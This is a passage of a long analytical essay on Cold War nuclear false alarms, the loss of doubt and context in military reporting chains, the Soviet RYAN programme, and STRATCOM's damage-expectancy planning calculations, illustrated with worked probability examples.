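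In November, officers could dismiss the warning partly because working sensors had detected no launches. In March the missiles were real, so officers had to wait for a better estimate of where they would land. Officers can wait five minutes when missiles are coming from the other side of the Pacific, but the same wait would have used up much more of the available time if a submarine had fired from close to the American coast.

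### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These filler messages used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 an integrated circuit in the equipment that prepared the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so different command posts received different numbers.

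NORAD's own screen never showed the false missiles because, as Brown explained to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), information reached it by another route. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD also could not see what it was sending elsewhere. The officers responsible for the assessment therefore had a clear display while their colleagues elsewhere saw hundreds or thousands of missiles.

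The first false display of this kind came on 28 May. For six seconds SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, and the alternate command center briefly displayed thousands as well. Officers recognised the error, and NORAD began a technical investigation. The fault came back on 3 June at about 2.26 a.m. and lasted about half an hour. This table follows Brown's account:

| Time after first false display | SAC | NMCC | NORAD |
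|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Under 2 minutes | Crews ordered to aircraft to start engines | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6 minutes | Screen shows 2,020 missiles | Nothing | Nothing |
| 12 minutes | Alert continues | Screen shows 200 missiles, and later 220 ICBMs that had already landed | Nothing |
| 32 minutes | Alert continues | Threat assessment conference ends | Assessment already given: no attack |
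| 33 minutes | Alert ends | | |

SAC's staff phoned NORAD soon after the first missiles appeared on the display, and NORAD told them it had no sign of a launch. The SAC controller still sent crews to their aircraft, because the standing instruction was to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of attack. When the display cleared, SAC told the crews to shut down their engines but stay in the aircraft, and then more missiles appeared on the display.

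The NMCC's duty officer convened a missile display conference after false missiles appeared on the NMCC's screen too. According to Hart and Goldwater, staff at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected any missiles, the numbers didn't follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and the displays differed between command posts. Nobody had reported an explosion either, even though 220 missiles had supposedly landed.

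Hart and Goldwater report that the duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. In Pacific Command, however, a threat assessment conference was a signal to prepare the airborne command post for take-off. NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat, but the aircraft took off anyway and stayed up for several hours. In 2012, when most of Brown's memo was still redacted, the National Security Archive wrote that the reasons for the launch "remain mysterious". In the fuller text, the Department of Defense explanation is simply that a conference had been convened. Pacific Command had received the signal for a serious threat without learning that the conference was meant to confirm there was none.

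In another error during the same conference, Atlantic Command reported signs of submarine-launched missiles, according to NORAD's chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980). Anyone on the line who took this for an independent report might have become more worried just as the duty officer was trying to close the incident.

To find the fault, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration again, after installing software to catch a repeat of the error. The error returned on 6 June, and the software did not immediately identify it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the NMCC's showed 6 and the alternate NMCC's showed 2,020. Crews started their engines a second time. But the NMCC convened a display conference within two minutes, NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile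 Attack* (1980), Odom's White House note from that day, records that officers did not escalate the incident to a threat assessment conference and that the president's airborne command post did not move.

On 5 June, Carter read a fact sheet about the 3 June alarm, and Brzezinski (1980) sent it back to the Pentagon with two questions from the president. Brown was much franker about the equipment in his 7 June memo to Carter. He wrote that the false alerts had further weakened his confidence in NORAD's computers and that he considered the situation very serious, but he remained confident that people would prevent any irreversible action.

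Investigators blamed the circuit, which cost 46 cents. In July, however, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside that sentence. The National Security Archive suggests that NORAD had reproduced the fault on 6 June but could not do so in later attempts.

### Brzezinski's night call

Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later became secretary of defense, tells a more alarming story in his memoir, which the National Security Archive quotes. At three in the morning, Odom woke Brzezinski to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He told Odom to confirm that SAC was launching its planes, and said he would wait for another call confirming the attack and its targets before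 phoning Carter.

Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he assumed everyone would be dead within half an hour. Brzezinski was about a minute away from phoning Carter when a third call came from Odom, who told him that no other warning system had detected a launch.

The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour better, since the false displays began at 2.26 that morning. It also fits the numbers reasonably well, because the June displays showed 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles. Odom, who wrote that he had "monitored the call last night", described the June conference call as eerie. But Gates says somebody had put exercise tapes into the computer, which seems to match the November alarm. In his 1996 book, Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and one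 of them may have combined the two alarms.

If the June date is right, duty officers and Brzezinski understood the same warning very differently. Brown wrote that the officers knew from the beginning that the June alarms were probably false, because their displays showed no sensor indications. By Gates's account, Brzezinski first received two counts of missiles and learned about the missing sensor reports only in the third call. He was preparing to phone the president even though nobody had convened a missile attack conference. So a false warning may have travelled higher than the record of formal conferences shows.

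The story is too uncertain to show what Carter would have heard or done. Even in Gates's version, Brzezinski asked for confirmation before calling him. Still, if reporting what the sensors showed had taken a few more minutes, Brzezinski could have called the president about a false alarm.

### The repairs, and the procedure since

NORAD removed the field for the number of missiles from the filler messages. Engineers added software to check that outgoing messages matched the input data, and gave NORAD a screen showing what it was transmitting. The command posts opened permanent voice lines so that officers could quickly compare displays. A separate test facility, which might have prevented the November alarm, began operating in September 1980.

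NORAD also switched to its backup computer, which used different hardware and software. This arrangement was safer, and all the command posts would receive the same information, but Brown warned that NORAD would lose some of the displays its officers used to assess an attack in detail.

New SAC rules also required controllers, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data arriving directly from the sensors. According to Budura, SAC would no longer raise its readiness until NORAD stated medium or high confidence in the system or direct sensor data arrived. These changes reduced the chance of a repeat of 3 June but made SAC somewhat slower to respond. Hart and Goldwater had defended the early alerts as prudent, because bombers had only a few minutes to escape an attack and starting their engines did not commit anyone to using the bombers.

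In 1985–86 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) found that the command posts still did not process warning data identically. In June 1980, disagreement between displays had helped officers spot a fault. If displays could also disagree because the posts processed data differently, officers would have had more trouble telling whether a disagreement meant a fault.

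Much less is public about the conferences today. The Joint Chiefs redefined them after June 1980, and published accounts do not give the current rules for moving from one to the next or the exact words in which commanders state their confidence. Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, describes a graduated process broadly similar to the Cold War one.

Hart and Goldwater recommended that one commander decide whether the country was under attack and another decide how to respond. Nobody they consulted disagreed, though they found that almost nobody had formally studied the question. Current arrangements only partly follow this recommendation, because STRATCOM has the nuclear mission and also validates warnings from outside North America.

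### How dangerous the alarms were

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, holds that officers recognised every false warning as false before it reached the point of a presidential decision. Hart and Goldwater took a similar view of June 1980, writing that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the faulty equipment's output. Several safeguards did work. Officers had access to sensor data, they talked to one another, and sending bomber crews to their aircraft was still many steps away from an attack.

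The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the same false alerts could have had worse outcomes during Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis, when officers might have been jumpier and launched the bombers. Sagan treats the alarms as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in a complex system, and criticises defence officials for blaming cheap chips and wrong tapes instead of how they had designed and run the system.

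The launches of March 1980 show how the first of these coincidences could happen. In June, officers relied heavily on the sensors having detected nothing. If the chip had failed on the night of the Kuril exercise, they would have had false missiles on some screens and real Soviet missiles in the sensor data. They might still have worked out which were false from the numbers and the differences between displays, but it would probably have taken longer. In a political crisis they would also have had better reason to expect an attack, so two matching alarms would have been more likely to mean a real one, even though a shared fault could have caused both.

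A false alarm could also have made it harder to recognise a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the June data were wrong. They asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began with similar stray data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real warning. The officers' good record of dismissing false warnings does not show whether they would have recognised a real one, because they never received one.

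The record is also too short to establish that the procedure was very reliable. Seven threat assessment conferences are known from the first half of 1978 and from 1979–80, and none led to a missile attack conference. If, for illustration, each had an independent 10% chance of ending in a wrong judgement that an attack was under way, all seven would still have ended correctly about 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The true risk may have been far smaller. The 147 display conferences are some evidence for that, but most of them were probably easier cases.

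The analyst Bruce Blair argues in the same National Security Archive account that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war planners adopted a launch-under-attack option. With that option, he argues, leaders might no longer wait for confirmation that an attack had begun. On this view, the danger of a false warning depends on how leaders are prepared to respond as well as on how well officers assess it.

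Soviet leaders could react to American precautions too. After the November alarm, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and complained about reports that senior American leaders had not been told of it. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshal Shulman, the secretary of state's adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed in a State Department (1979) memo, asking whether Americans wouldn't also worry about a similar false alert in the Soviet Union. He added that such alerts were not rare and that "complacency" about handling them disturbed him. In June 1980, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in turn, creating a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as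 good as the American ones.

In July 1980, one of Carter's advisers proposed a White House study of accidental nuclear war. Odom (1980) argued against it in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*. He wrote that the Pentagon had already carried out a large study, and that another would reduce public confidence and could start debates that "we cannot win" about the vulnerability of command systems. His objection was partly political, but it gives some support to Sagan's complaint that officials were reluctant to examine the wider system. Although Odom had found the October alarm chilling and the June call eerie, he still preferred to leave the matter with the Pentagon, which ran the warning system.

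## How doubt and context are lost between levels

Pacific Command launched its airborne command post in June 1980 because it had been told of a conference but not the reason for it. March and Simon (1993) call this kind of loss "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations*, a study of organisational decision-making first published in 1958. It occurs when someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence or the doubts that came with it.

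The loss builds up with each report. Suppose a radar operator sees a track and thinks it is probably a missile, although an old rocket stage is due to fall out of orbit that day. The operator reports a valid track, probably a missile. The watch officer, who has heard nothing about the rocket stage, tells the command post that the radar has detected a missile. The command post tells the conference that radar has confirmed an attack. Each has passed on a roughly fair version of what they heard, but nobody on the conference knows that there was another possible explanation.

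March and Simon pointed out that people who receive a conclusion without the evidence can't check it, so they mostly have to trust the sender. They also noted that the people who turn evidence into conclusions gain influence, because everyone after them tends to treat those conclusions as facts. But an organisation could hardly work otherwise. If every level re-examined what the radar had detected, they wouldn't finish before the missile landed.

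Passing everything on is also a problem, as Roberta Wohlstetter described in her study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The Los Angeles Times summarises her distinction between signals and noise in *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. Signals were information that pointed to the attack, such as decoded Japanese cables and ship movements. Noise was the mass of conflicting or mistaken information that reached officials in the same weeks. The two are fairly easy to tell apart afterwards, but nothing in a cable marks it as a signal when it arrives. An aide who removes the noise for a superior is therefore guessing what will matter.

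### One phrase for many probabilities

Suppose a NORAD officer on a conference call says "high confidence" whenever the probability of an attack is 80% or more. The officer would be wrong one time in five at 80% and one time in a hundred at 99%, so the same phrase would cover a twentyfold difference in the risk of error.

For many decisions this hardly matters. Starting a bomber's engines is cheap and easy to undo, so it may be sensible at either figure, or even at 5%. An irreversible act demands more certainty. If *p* is the probability of an attack, *F* the harm from launching when there is no attack and *M* the harm from failing to launch when there is one, launching does less expected harm only if

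*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If *F* is 19 times *M*, the probability must exceed 95% to justify a launch. This ratio is invented, and many people would set the threshold higher or deny that any warning could justify a launch. But with a 95% threshold, a listener should wait at 80% and launch at 99%, and "high confidence" could describe either probability.

Suppose the two cases come up equally often, and count *M* as 1 unit of harm and *F* as 19:

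| What the decision-maker hears | What the decision-maker does | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| The probability itself | Waits at 80%, launches at 99% | about 0.5 |
| "High confidence", knowing it covers both | Always waits, because the average is 89.5% | about 0.9 |
| "High confidence", taking it to mean 99% | Always launches | about 2.0 |

The phrase costs something even to a listener who knows exactly how officers use it. It costs much more to one who misunderstands it.

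Confidence terms can also conceal a judgement about consequences. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats an analyst's decision to raise an alarm as depending partly on what the analyst thinks the decision-maker prefers. An analyst whose superior hates false alarms might wait for 95% certainty before claiming high confidence, while a colleague with a more anxious superior might claim it at 70%. The term "high confidence" would then reflect both what the analyst believes and what the analyst thinks the listener wants.

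One remedy is to state rough odds. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a review of how American agencies had judged Soviet fears of war in the early 1980s, suggested phrases such as "slightly better than even" or "two to one" for the most important intelligence estimates. Odds take no longer to say than "high confidence", though they can suggest more precision than anyone has. An officer who says 80% after thousands of comparable cases knows more than one who says 80% on a hunch. A range, such as 60% to 95% for the hunch, would convey some of that difference.

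### What a summary can and cannot add

A theorem called the data-processing inequality sets a limit on every summary. Let *X* be whether an attack is under way, *Y* the evidence, and *Z* a summary that somebody makes from *Y* alone. Then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula means that a summary can't contain more information about the attack than the evidence did, whether an officer or a language model writes it. An expert's summary may still tell a reader something new. For example, an analyst who remembers the Soviet exercise calendar can add it to a report of missile launches, but the calendar then counts as part of the evidence.

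A summary can sometimes be as informative as the full evidence for one question but nearly useless for another. If a president only needed to know whether an attack was under way, a correctly calculated likelihood ratio would preserve everything relevant in thousands of sensor readings. But the president could not learn from that ratio who had launched the missiles or whether the launch was an accident.

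The mathematician David Blackwell proved a related result about decisions in the early 1950s. Suppose report B is a degraded version of report A, meaning that someone could produce B by discarding, merging or randomly altering what is in A, without new information about the world. Then an ideal reasoner who has A can do at least as well as one who has B, whatever the decision, the prior probabilities and how bad each kind of error would be. This is because anyone with A could make B from it and act on that. Blackwell also proved the converse, which is harder to show. If A is at least as useful as B for every possible decision, then B must be a degraded version of A. In the launch example, "high confidence" is a degraded version of the probability, which is why it never does better in the table.

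These results apply to a reasoner with unlimited capacity, who can read all the raw data without effort and ignore whatever doesn't help. They therefore don't show that a president should be sent all of it. Someone listening on a conference call can take in little, and may in practice be choosing between a summary and a small, unsorted part of the evidence.

In another example with invented numbers, 100 reports have come in, five of them bear on whether an attack is real, and the listener has time for ten. If the listener picks ten at random, there is a 58% chance of missing all five. An aide who recognises a relevant report four times out of five would deliver four of the five on average. The listener would then get far more information about the attack than from a random selection, even though the aide has added none.

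So a good summary can improve a real decision, even though it could never improve an ideal one. How much it helps depends on what the aide considers relevant. If the aide believes that attacks always follow a political crisis, and this one doesn't, the aide may discard all five reports for the same reason. A random sample might have included one. Neither theorem determines how far to condense the evidence, because that depends on the listener, the time available and how well the aide understands the problem.

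### One source counted twice

A listener who receives conclusions without their sources may count the same evidence more than once. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 100 before any report arrives, and one source then sends a report of an attack that has a likelihood ratio of 20:

(1 ÷ 100) × 20 = 0.2, or odds of 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%

Now suppose the source's report goes to two staffs, and each tells the leader that it has indications of an attack. A leader who takes these for separate findings will multiply by 20 twice:

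(1 ÷ 100) × 20 × 20 = 4, or odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%

The apparent probability has risen from 17% to 80%, though nothing has happened to justify the increase. If a third staff passed on the same report, it would reach about 99%. An officer who uses "high confidence" for any probability above 80% could then sincerely use it for a warning whose probability should be 17%.

Once the leader has heard the first staff's message, the correct likelihood ratio for the second is 1. The second message would have arrived whether the source was right or wrong, so it adds nothing. In practice, the second staff may have done some checking of its own. If that checking had a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined odds would be 0.6, and the probability about 38%. To weigh the second message correctly, the leader needs to know what the staffs share. Asking whether everyone agrees won't reveal this,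 but asking each staff where its information came from might, if someone has recorded its provenance.

Historians face the same problem with Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise of 7–11 November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. According to many accounts, Soviet leaders wrongly believed it was cover for a real attack, and nuclear war nearly followed. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, traces most of the evidence for this to four books published between 1988 and 1995. All four relied on the recollections of one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Many later authors relied on those books. Gordievsky may have been right, but the four books together provide little more evidence on this point than one would alone.

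### RYAN and the officers who did not believe their own reports

Gordievsky's best-known subject was RYAN (also written RYaN or VRYAN), a Soviet intelligence programme named after the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, Andropov ordered a special institute inside the KGB to have its first instructions for foreign stations ready by November. Its staff protested that they needed more time, and some officers in the field reportedly thought the instructions were poor because they had been rushed.

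The instructions told officers to look for signs of preparation for war. Some were obvious, such as changes at military bases and the activities of the US National Security Council. Stranger ones included the flow of gold on Wall Street, the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings, and, for the London station, activity at banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

None of the political officers in London who worked on RYAN believed an attack was imminent. Two of them told the head of the station that Moscow was wrong to think the United States was preparing to start a war. They also suspected the station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demands. Most of the station had grown more sceptical by March 1984, but its officers kept forwarding whatever they could find.

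That month the head of the London station told the officer in charge of RYAN material to report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England, which the station had learned about from a British newspaper. The report went to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format the station hadn't used for more than three years. A junior officer sent a second urgent message after hearing a BBC report on cruise missiles. KGB field reports usually left out specific sources, so a reader in Moscow may not have known that the news was already public, or that the officers who sent it saw no sign of an attack in it.

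In the earlier examples, someone left out a doubt. Here, the form of the message also implied a belief that the sender didn't hold. Moscow reinforced the habit. When London reported a local campaign for blood donors because it matched an item on the list of indicators, headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. The Board describes a cycle in which the leaders' concern led to more reporting, which increased their concern.

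A blood drive is weak evidence of a coming war because it is about as likely in peacetime as before a war, which gives it a likelihood ratio close to 1. Long lists of indicators make weak evidence look stronger. Suppose officers check 50 indicators, and each has a 10% chance of turning up in any peaceful fortnight. On average, five will turn up every fortnight in peacetime. If the officers report those five but not the 45 that were absent, headquarters will receive a steady supply of warnings mainly because its list is long.

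From February 1983, Moscow required stations to send RYAN reports every two weeks even if they had nothing new, the first time KGB stations had to submit negative reports. A record of failed searches would have helped headquarters judge the few successes. But the London station often missed the deadline, and an officer who must send something to an anxious headquarters has a reason to report even a blood drive. In a monograph on the war scare, the CIA (1997) wrote that the KGB had "eschewed proper tradecraft" in collecting this material.

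### The computer model

The other part of RYAN was a computer model of the balance of power. The KGB began developing it in the mid-1970s and put it into service in 1979, having told the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership body, that it could no longer assess the balance without one. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reports that the model had about 40,000 weighted elements and that some 200 employees fed it data. Its designers reportedly chose military, political and economic factors they thought had been decisive in the Second World War.

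The model scored Soviet power on a scale that fixed the United States at 100. The KGB's specialists considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60, though they preferred 70, and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The Politburo reportedly received results once a month.

A score of 45 is an extreme summary. A leader who saw only the score couldn't tell whether it had fallen because of a bad harvest, new American missiles or a change in the model's weights. The score also measured relative strength, not the probability of an attack. The KGB's analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. No amount of data on budgets and labour could test this assumption, because the model was built on it.

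The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. But it wrote that it was "not clear" how much the model drove the Politburo's thinking. It had no evidence that the Politburo had based contingency plans on the results, and the model was apparently not tied to any military plans.

### How far RYAN moved Soviet leaders

Scholars disagree about how much RYAN mattered to top Soviet leaders. The Board concluded that the war scare was real, at least in the minds of some Soviet leaders. During Able Archer 83, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to military units, and the Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence flights, many more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. The Board thought Soviet military leaders might have been seriously concerned that the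 exercise was cover for an attack, although it found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge".

Miles argues that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time. He draws on the archives of the Soviet Union's former Warsaw Pact allies and observes that the scholars who use such sources most are also the most sceptical of the story. Russian memoirs of the period don't mention Able Archer. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, named the shooting down of a Korean airliner that September as the most dangerous episode of the 1980s. The KGB documents that Gordievsky smuggled out confirm that RYAN existed, but none connects it directly to the exercise. The KGB's archives have never been generally open, so this absence of evidence is informative but not conclusive.

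Miles also quotes a private conversation from July 1981 in which Andropov told Erich Mielke, the head of East Germany's secret police, that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start" one. Two months earlier, Andropov had warned his own officers of a possible first strike. He may have changed his mind, or exaggerated to one of the two audiences. Or he may have believed something in between and his officers received only the alarming part, in which case RYAN lost doubt on the way down the chain of command as well as on the way up.

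The evidence that RYAN distorted reports is stronger than the evidence that it brought the world close to war. Even the account of the London station probably depends heavily on Gordievsky, who described its work to his British debriefers. Some retellings have also left out the Board's own caution. The Board called its account a plausible interpretation of a sizable but incomplete body of evidence, and said that it did not intend to have the final word. When the National Security Archive (2015) published the declassified report, it announced that the document "reveals that the 1983 War Scare was real".

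### What tends to go missing

American analysts had to interpret the same Soviet behaviour from the other side. In May and August 1984 the US intelligence agencies issued two joint estimates, both of which stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". The Board thought this was probably wrong, and Miles's evidence suggests that it may have been right. Either way, readers of the estimates did not receive a good picture of how uncertain the question was. Their handling and the RYAN reports suggest five things that tend to disappear as information moves up:

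- Alternative explanations. Deep in the text of the May estimate, analysts conceded that Soviet talk of war might reflect genuine worry about an attack, but their main conclusion dismissed the idea. The Board wanted estimates to set out each major explanation with its probability and the danger of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose genuine fear had only a 15% chance of being the right explanation, but dismissing it wrongly would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly taking propaganda seriously. The expected harm would be 3 units from dismissing it and 0.85 from taking it seriously, so even an unlikely explanation could deserve precautions.

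- Dissent. The national intelligence officer for warning thought the August draft far too categorical. Procedure did not allow him to comment in the estimate itself, so he wrote to its drafter. In June, William Casey, the director of central intelligence, had sent President Ronald Reagan a more worried assessment by the warning staff, which Reagan called "really scary". Some officials on the council responsible for the estimates were upset that this assessment had bypassed the usual coordination. The Board did not ask for more formal dissents, however, because it thought they could turn an estimate into a contest between agencies.

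- Dependence between sources. The August estimate repeated the central judgement of the May estimate in almost identical language. A busy reader could easily have taken this for a second finding, although the same intelligence community had produced both. Headquarters can create a similar problem by telling its stations what others have found. The KGB sent London its assessment that a NATO document on crisis communications was a significant sign of preparations for attack. If London had then reported the same document, Moscow might have counted it again.

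- Missing data. American analysts lacked information on the readiness of some Soviet units during Able Archer and assumed that those units had not raised it. The Board called this assumption potentially dangerous. Silence is good evidence only if somebody would probably have detected the activity. If monitoring would catch 90% of alerts, detecting nothing cuts the odds of an alert to a tenth of what they were. If it would catch 10%, the odds fall by only a tenth. "No sign of an alert" describes both cases.

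- The adversary's likely motive. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that Soviet leaders feared an American strike, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. KGB analysts, for their part, assumed that a sufficiently superior United States might attack. During Able Archer, American commanders in Europe had received no guidance about what a change in Soviet thinking might mean. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer for US air forces there, learned of the Soviet air alert and recommended against raising American readiness in response. The Board considered this the right decision, but thought that he had made it without knowing how frightened the other side might be.

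## How planning staffs narrow the options

War planners may have worked out a president's options years before an attack, for an imagined crisis. In the United States, the most detailed planning takes place at STRATCOM in Omaha, where planners reduce a huge number of possible strikes to the few a president could consider.

### From guidance to targets

The secretary of defense and then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs add more detailed instructions to the president's broad guidance before it reaches the planners. Lynn Eden, a Stanford researcher who was already talking to people about the war plans in the 1980s, writes in *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War* (2020) that the planners in Omaha also had their own translation of these instructions, called the "Blue Book". For many years, officials at higher levels did not know it existed.

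The wording of the guidance affects how much freedom planners have. One officer explained this to Eden with joke targets, which planners often used in place of real ones. If the guidance is to threaten the Soviet ability to hit ping-pong balls, and only one or two factories make paddles, planners have to target those factories. If the guidance is to attack toy production, they can choose the makers of baby rattles and spare other toy makers. A president who approved an attack on toy production would not have decided which factories, and therefore which towns, would be hit.

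STRATCOM and the regional military commands nominate and vet the targets. Planners then match weapons to the targets and choose aim points, sometimes so that one weapon damages several targets. In the next stage, which the Department of Defense calls force planning, they check these choices against the forces available, the time each weapon takes to get ready, and the countries it would fly over. They might, for example, reject an ICBM strike on North Korea because the missiles would cross Russia. That is probably a good reason, but a president who never saw the option wouldn't know that anyone had considered it.

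Eden describes matching weapons to targets as a mathematical optimisation. Planners have a damage goal for each class of target and look for the assignment of weapons that best meets these goals with the forces available. For massive industrial buildings, the goal might be a 90% chance of damage so severe that the owner would have to rebuild from scratch. Planners then simulate the attack many times with random variations. If only 70 out of 100 buildings suffer that much damage on average, they may assign more warheads, use different ones or move the aim points.

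An optimisation finds the plan that scores best on a measure somebody has chosen. Eden writes that civilian deaths do not appear in the planners' categories and formulas because killing civilians is not an objective. Planners can withhold attacks on major urban areas, and the Department of Defense describes analyses that limit how close a strike comes to civilians. So concern for civilians seems to limit what planners may do without affecting a plan's score. If so, a plan that would kill 10,000 civilians would score no better than one that would kill 100,000, provided both stayed within the limits and did the same damage to their targets.

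### What one planning number hides

STRATCOM's central measure of a plan's effects is damage expectancy, the probability of achieving the desired level of damage to a target. The calculation appears in STRATCOM instruction SI 526-01 of June 2020, which the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Most of the document remains classified, according to the Nautilus Institute's *United States Strategic Command Instruction SI 526-01* (2025), so the values that STRATCOM uses are not public. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, sets out the formula:

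damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

probability of arrival = pre-launch survivability × weapon system reliability × probability to penetrate × (1 − probability of clipping terrain)

The Department of Defense's public handbook gives the same formula without the terrain term. Hayes thinks that term might matter most for cruise missiles that fly close to the ground. The values below are invented.

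| Term | What it estimates | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-launch survivability | Chance that the weapon survives an enemy attack before launch | 0.95 |
| Weapon system reliability | Chance that it works and detonates at its aim point, ignoring enemy action | 0.9 |
| Probability to penetrate | Chance that it gets through enemy defences | 1 |
| 1 − probability of clipping terrain | Chance that terrain does not stop it on the way | 1 |
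| Probability of damage | Chance that it does the desired damage if it arrives | 0.9 |

The probability of arrival is then 0.95 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.855, and the damage expectancy is 0.855 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77. If planners assigned one such weapon to each of 100 targets, they would expect to do the desired damage to about 77.

Weapons with very different weaknesses can have the same damage expectancy. Suppose the values in the table describe an ICBM. A submarine missile that was certain to survive, with a reliability of 0.95 and a damage probability of 0.81, would also have a damage expectancy of 0.77. If an enemy attack destroyed half the ICBMs instead of 5%, the damage expectancy would fall to about 0.4 for the ICBM and stay at 0.77 for the submarine missile. An adviser who had been given only the 0.77 figure for each weapon would have had no reason to prefer the submarine missile.

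The inputs also differ in quality. The Air Force test-fires ICBMs and simulates launches partly to give STRATCOM figures for accuracy and reliability, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023). But nobody can test how many missiles would survive a real Russian attack, so that figure presumably comes from modelling and judgement. Once planners have multiplied the numbers together, someone who hears the result can't tell how much of it came from tests.

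STRATCOM leaves the reliability of command and control procedures out of the formula. This reliability is the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. The armed services have to measure and report it, but STRATCOM uses it only to find deficiencies and trends. If command reliability were 0.9, including it would lower the calculated chance of damaging the target from 0.77 to 0.77 × 0.9 ≈ 0.69.

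Even 0.69 could mislead, because it is an average that can describe two cases a president might view very differently. If each crew had an independent 10% chance of failing to carry out the order, an attack on 100 targets would damage roughly 69 of them each time. If a single communications failure had a 10% chance of cutting off every crew at once, the attack would damage about 77 targets nine times out of ten and none the rest of the time.

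STRATCOM may have good reasons for leaving command reliability out. If an order were equally likely to reach either of two weapons, including that likelihood would not change which weapon was the better choice for a planner. Command reliability would matter more to a president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons at all. It is also hard to estimate for wartime. Hayes cites a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, who argued that no single probability could usefully describe communications during a nuclear attack, because links would fail and perhaps recover as the attack went on.

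Peacetime results are weak evidence of how nuclear communications would perform in a war. General John Hyten told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear forces once in his 27 months in charge of STRATCOM, but he couldn't really explain why the system was so dependable. For the radio links between its airborne command posts and the missile sites, STRATCOM considers 99% connectivity satisfactory and anything below 96% unacceptable. Hayes thinks such precise thresholds may give false confidence.

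Hayes also suggests that the figures may create an illusion of control and so make a president more inclined to act. This is speculative, since he does not show that any president has seen them. But they do seem likely to mislead a president who did. The Department of Defense says that a president would hear how likely nuclear weapons were to achieve the objectives. Someone who was told "77%" would probably take it as the overall chance of success, but the figure assumes that the order reaches the crew and that the crew carries it out.

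### Why planners left out fire

In her 2004 book *Whole World on Fire*, Eden asked why American planners had calculated blast damage for half a century but ignored fire damage. She wrote that a nuclear firestorm "would extend two to five times farther than blast damage", according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*. Because area grows with the square of distance, such a fire would cover 4 to 25 times as much ground as the blast damage.

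Eden's explanation, summarised in the Belfer Center's *Whole World on Fire*, starts with the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. The doctrine led the Air Force to develop very good predictions of blast but, for many years, no comparable knowledge of fire. Experts outside the military reinforced this difference. Eden calls an organisation's habitual way of choosing and solving problems an "organizational frame". In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) says she also considered whether planners avoided the subject because they found mass fire too horrible or feared the public's reaction, but found no sign of either.

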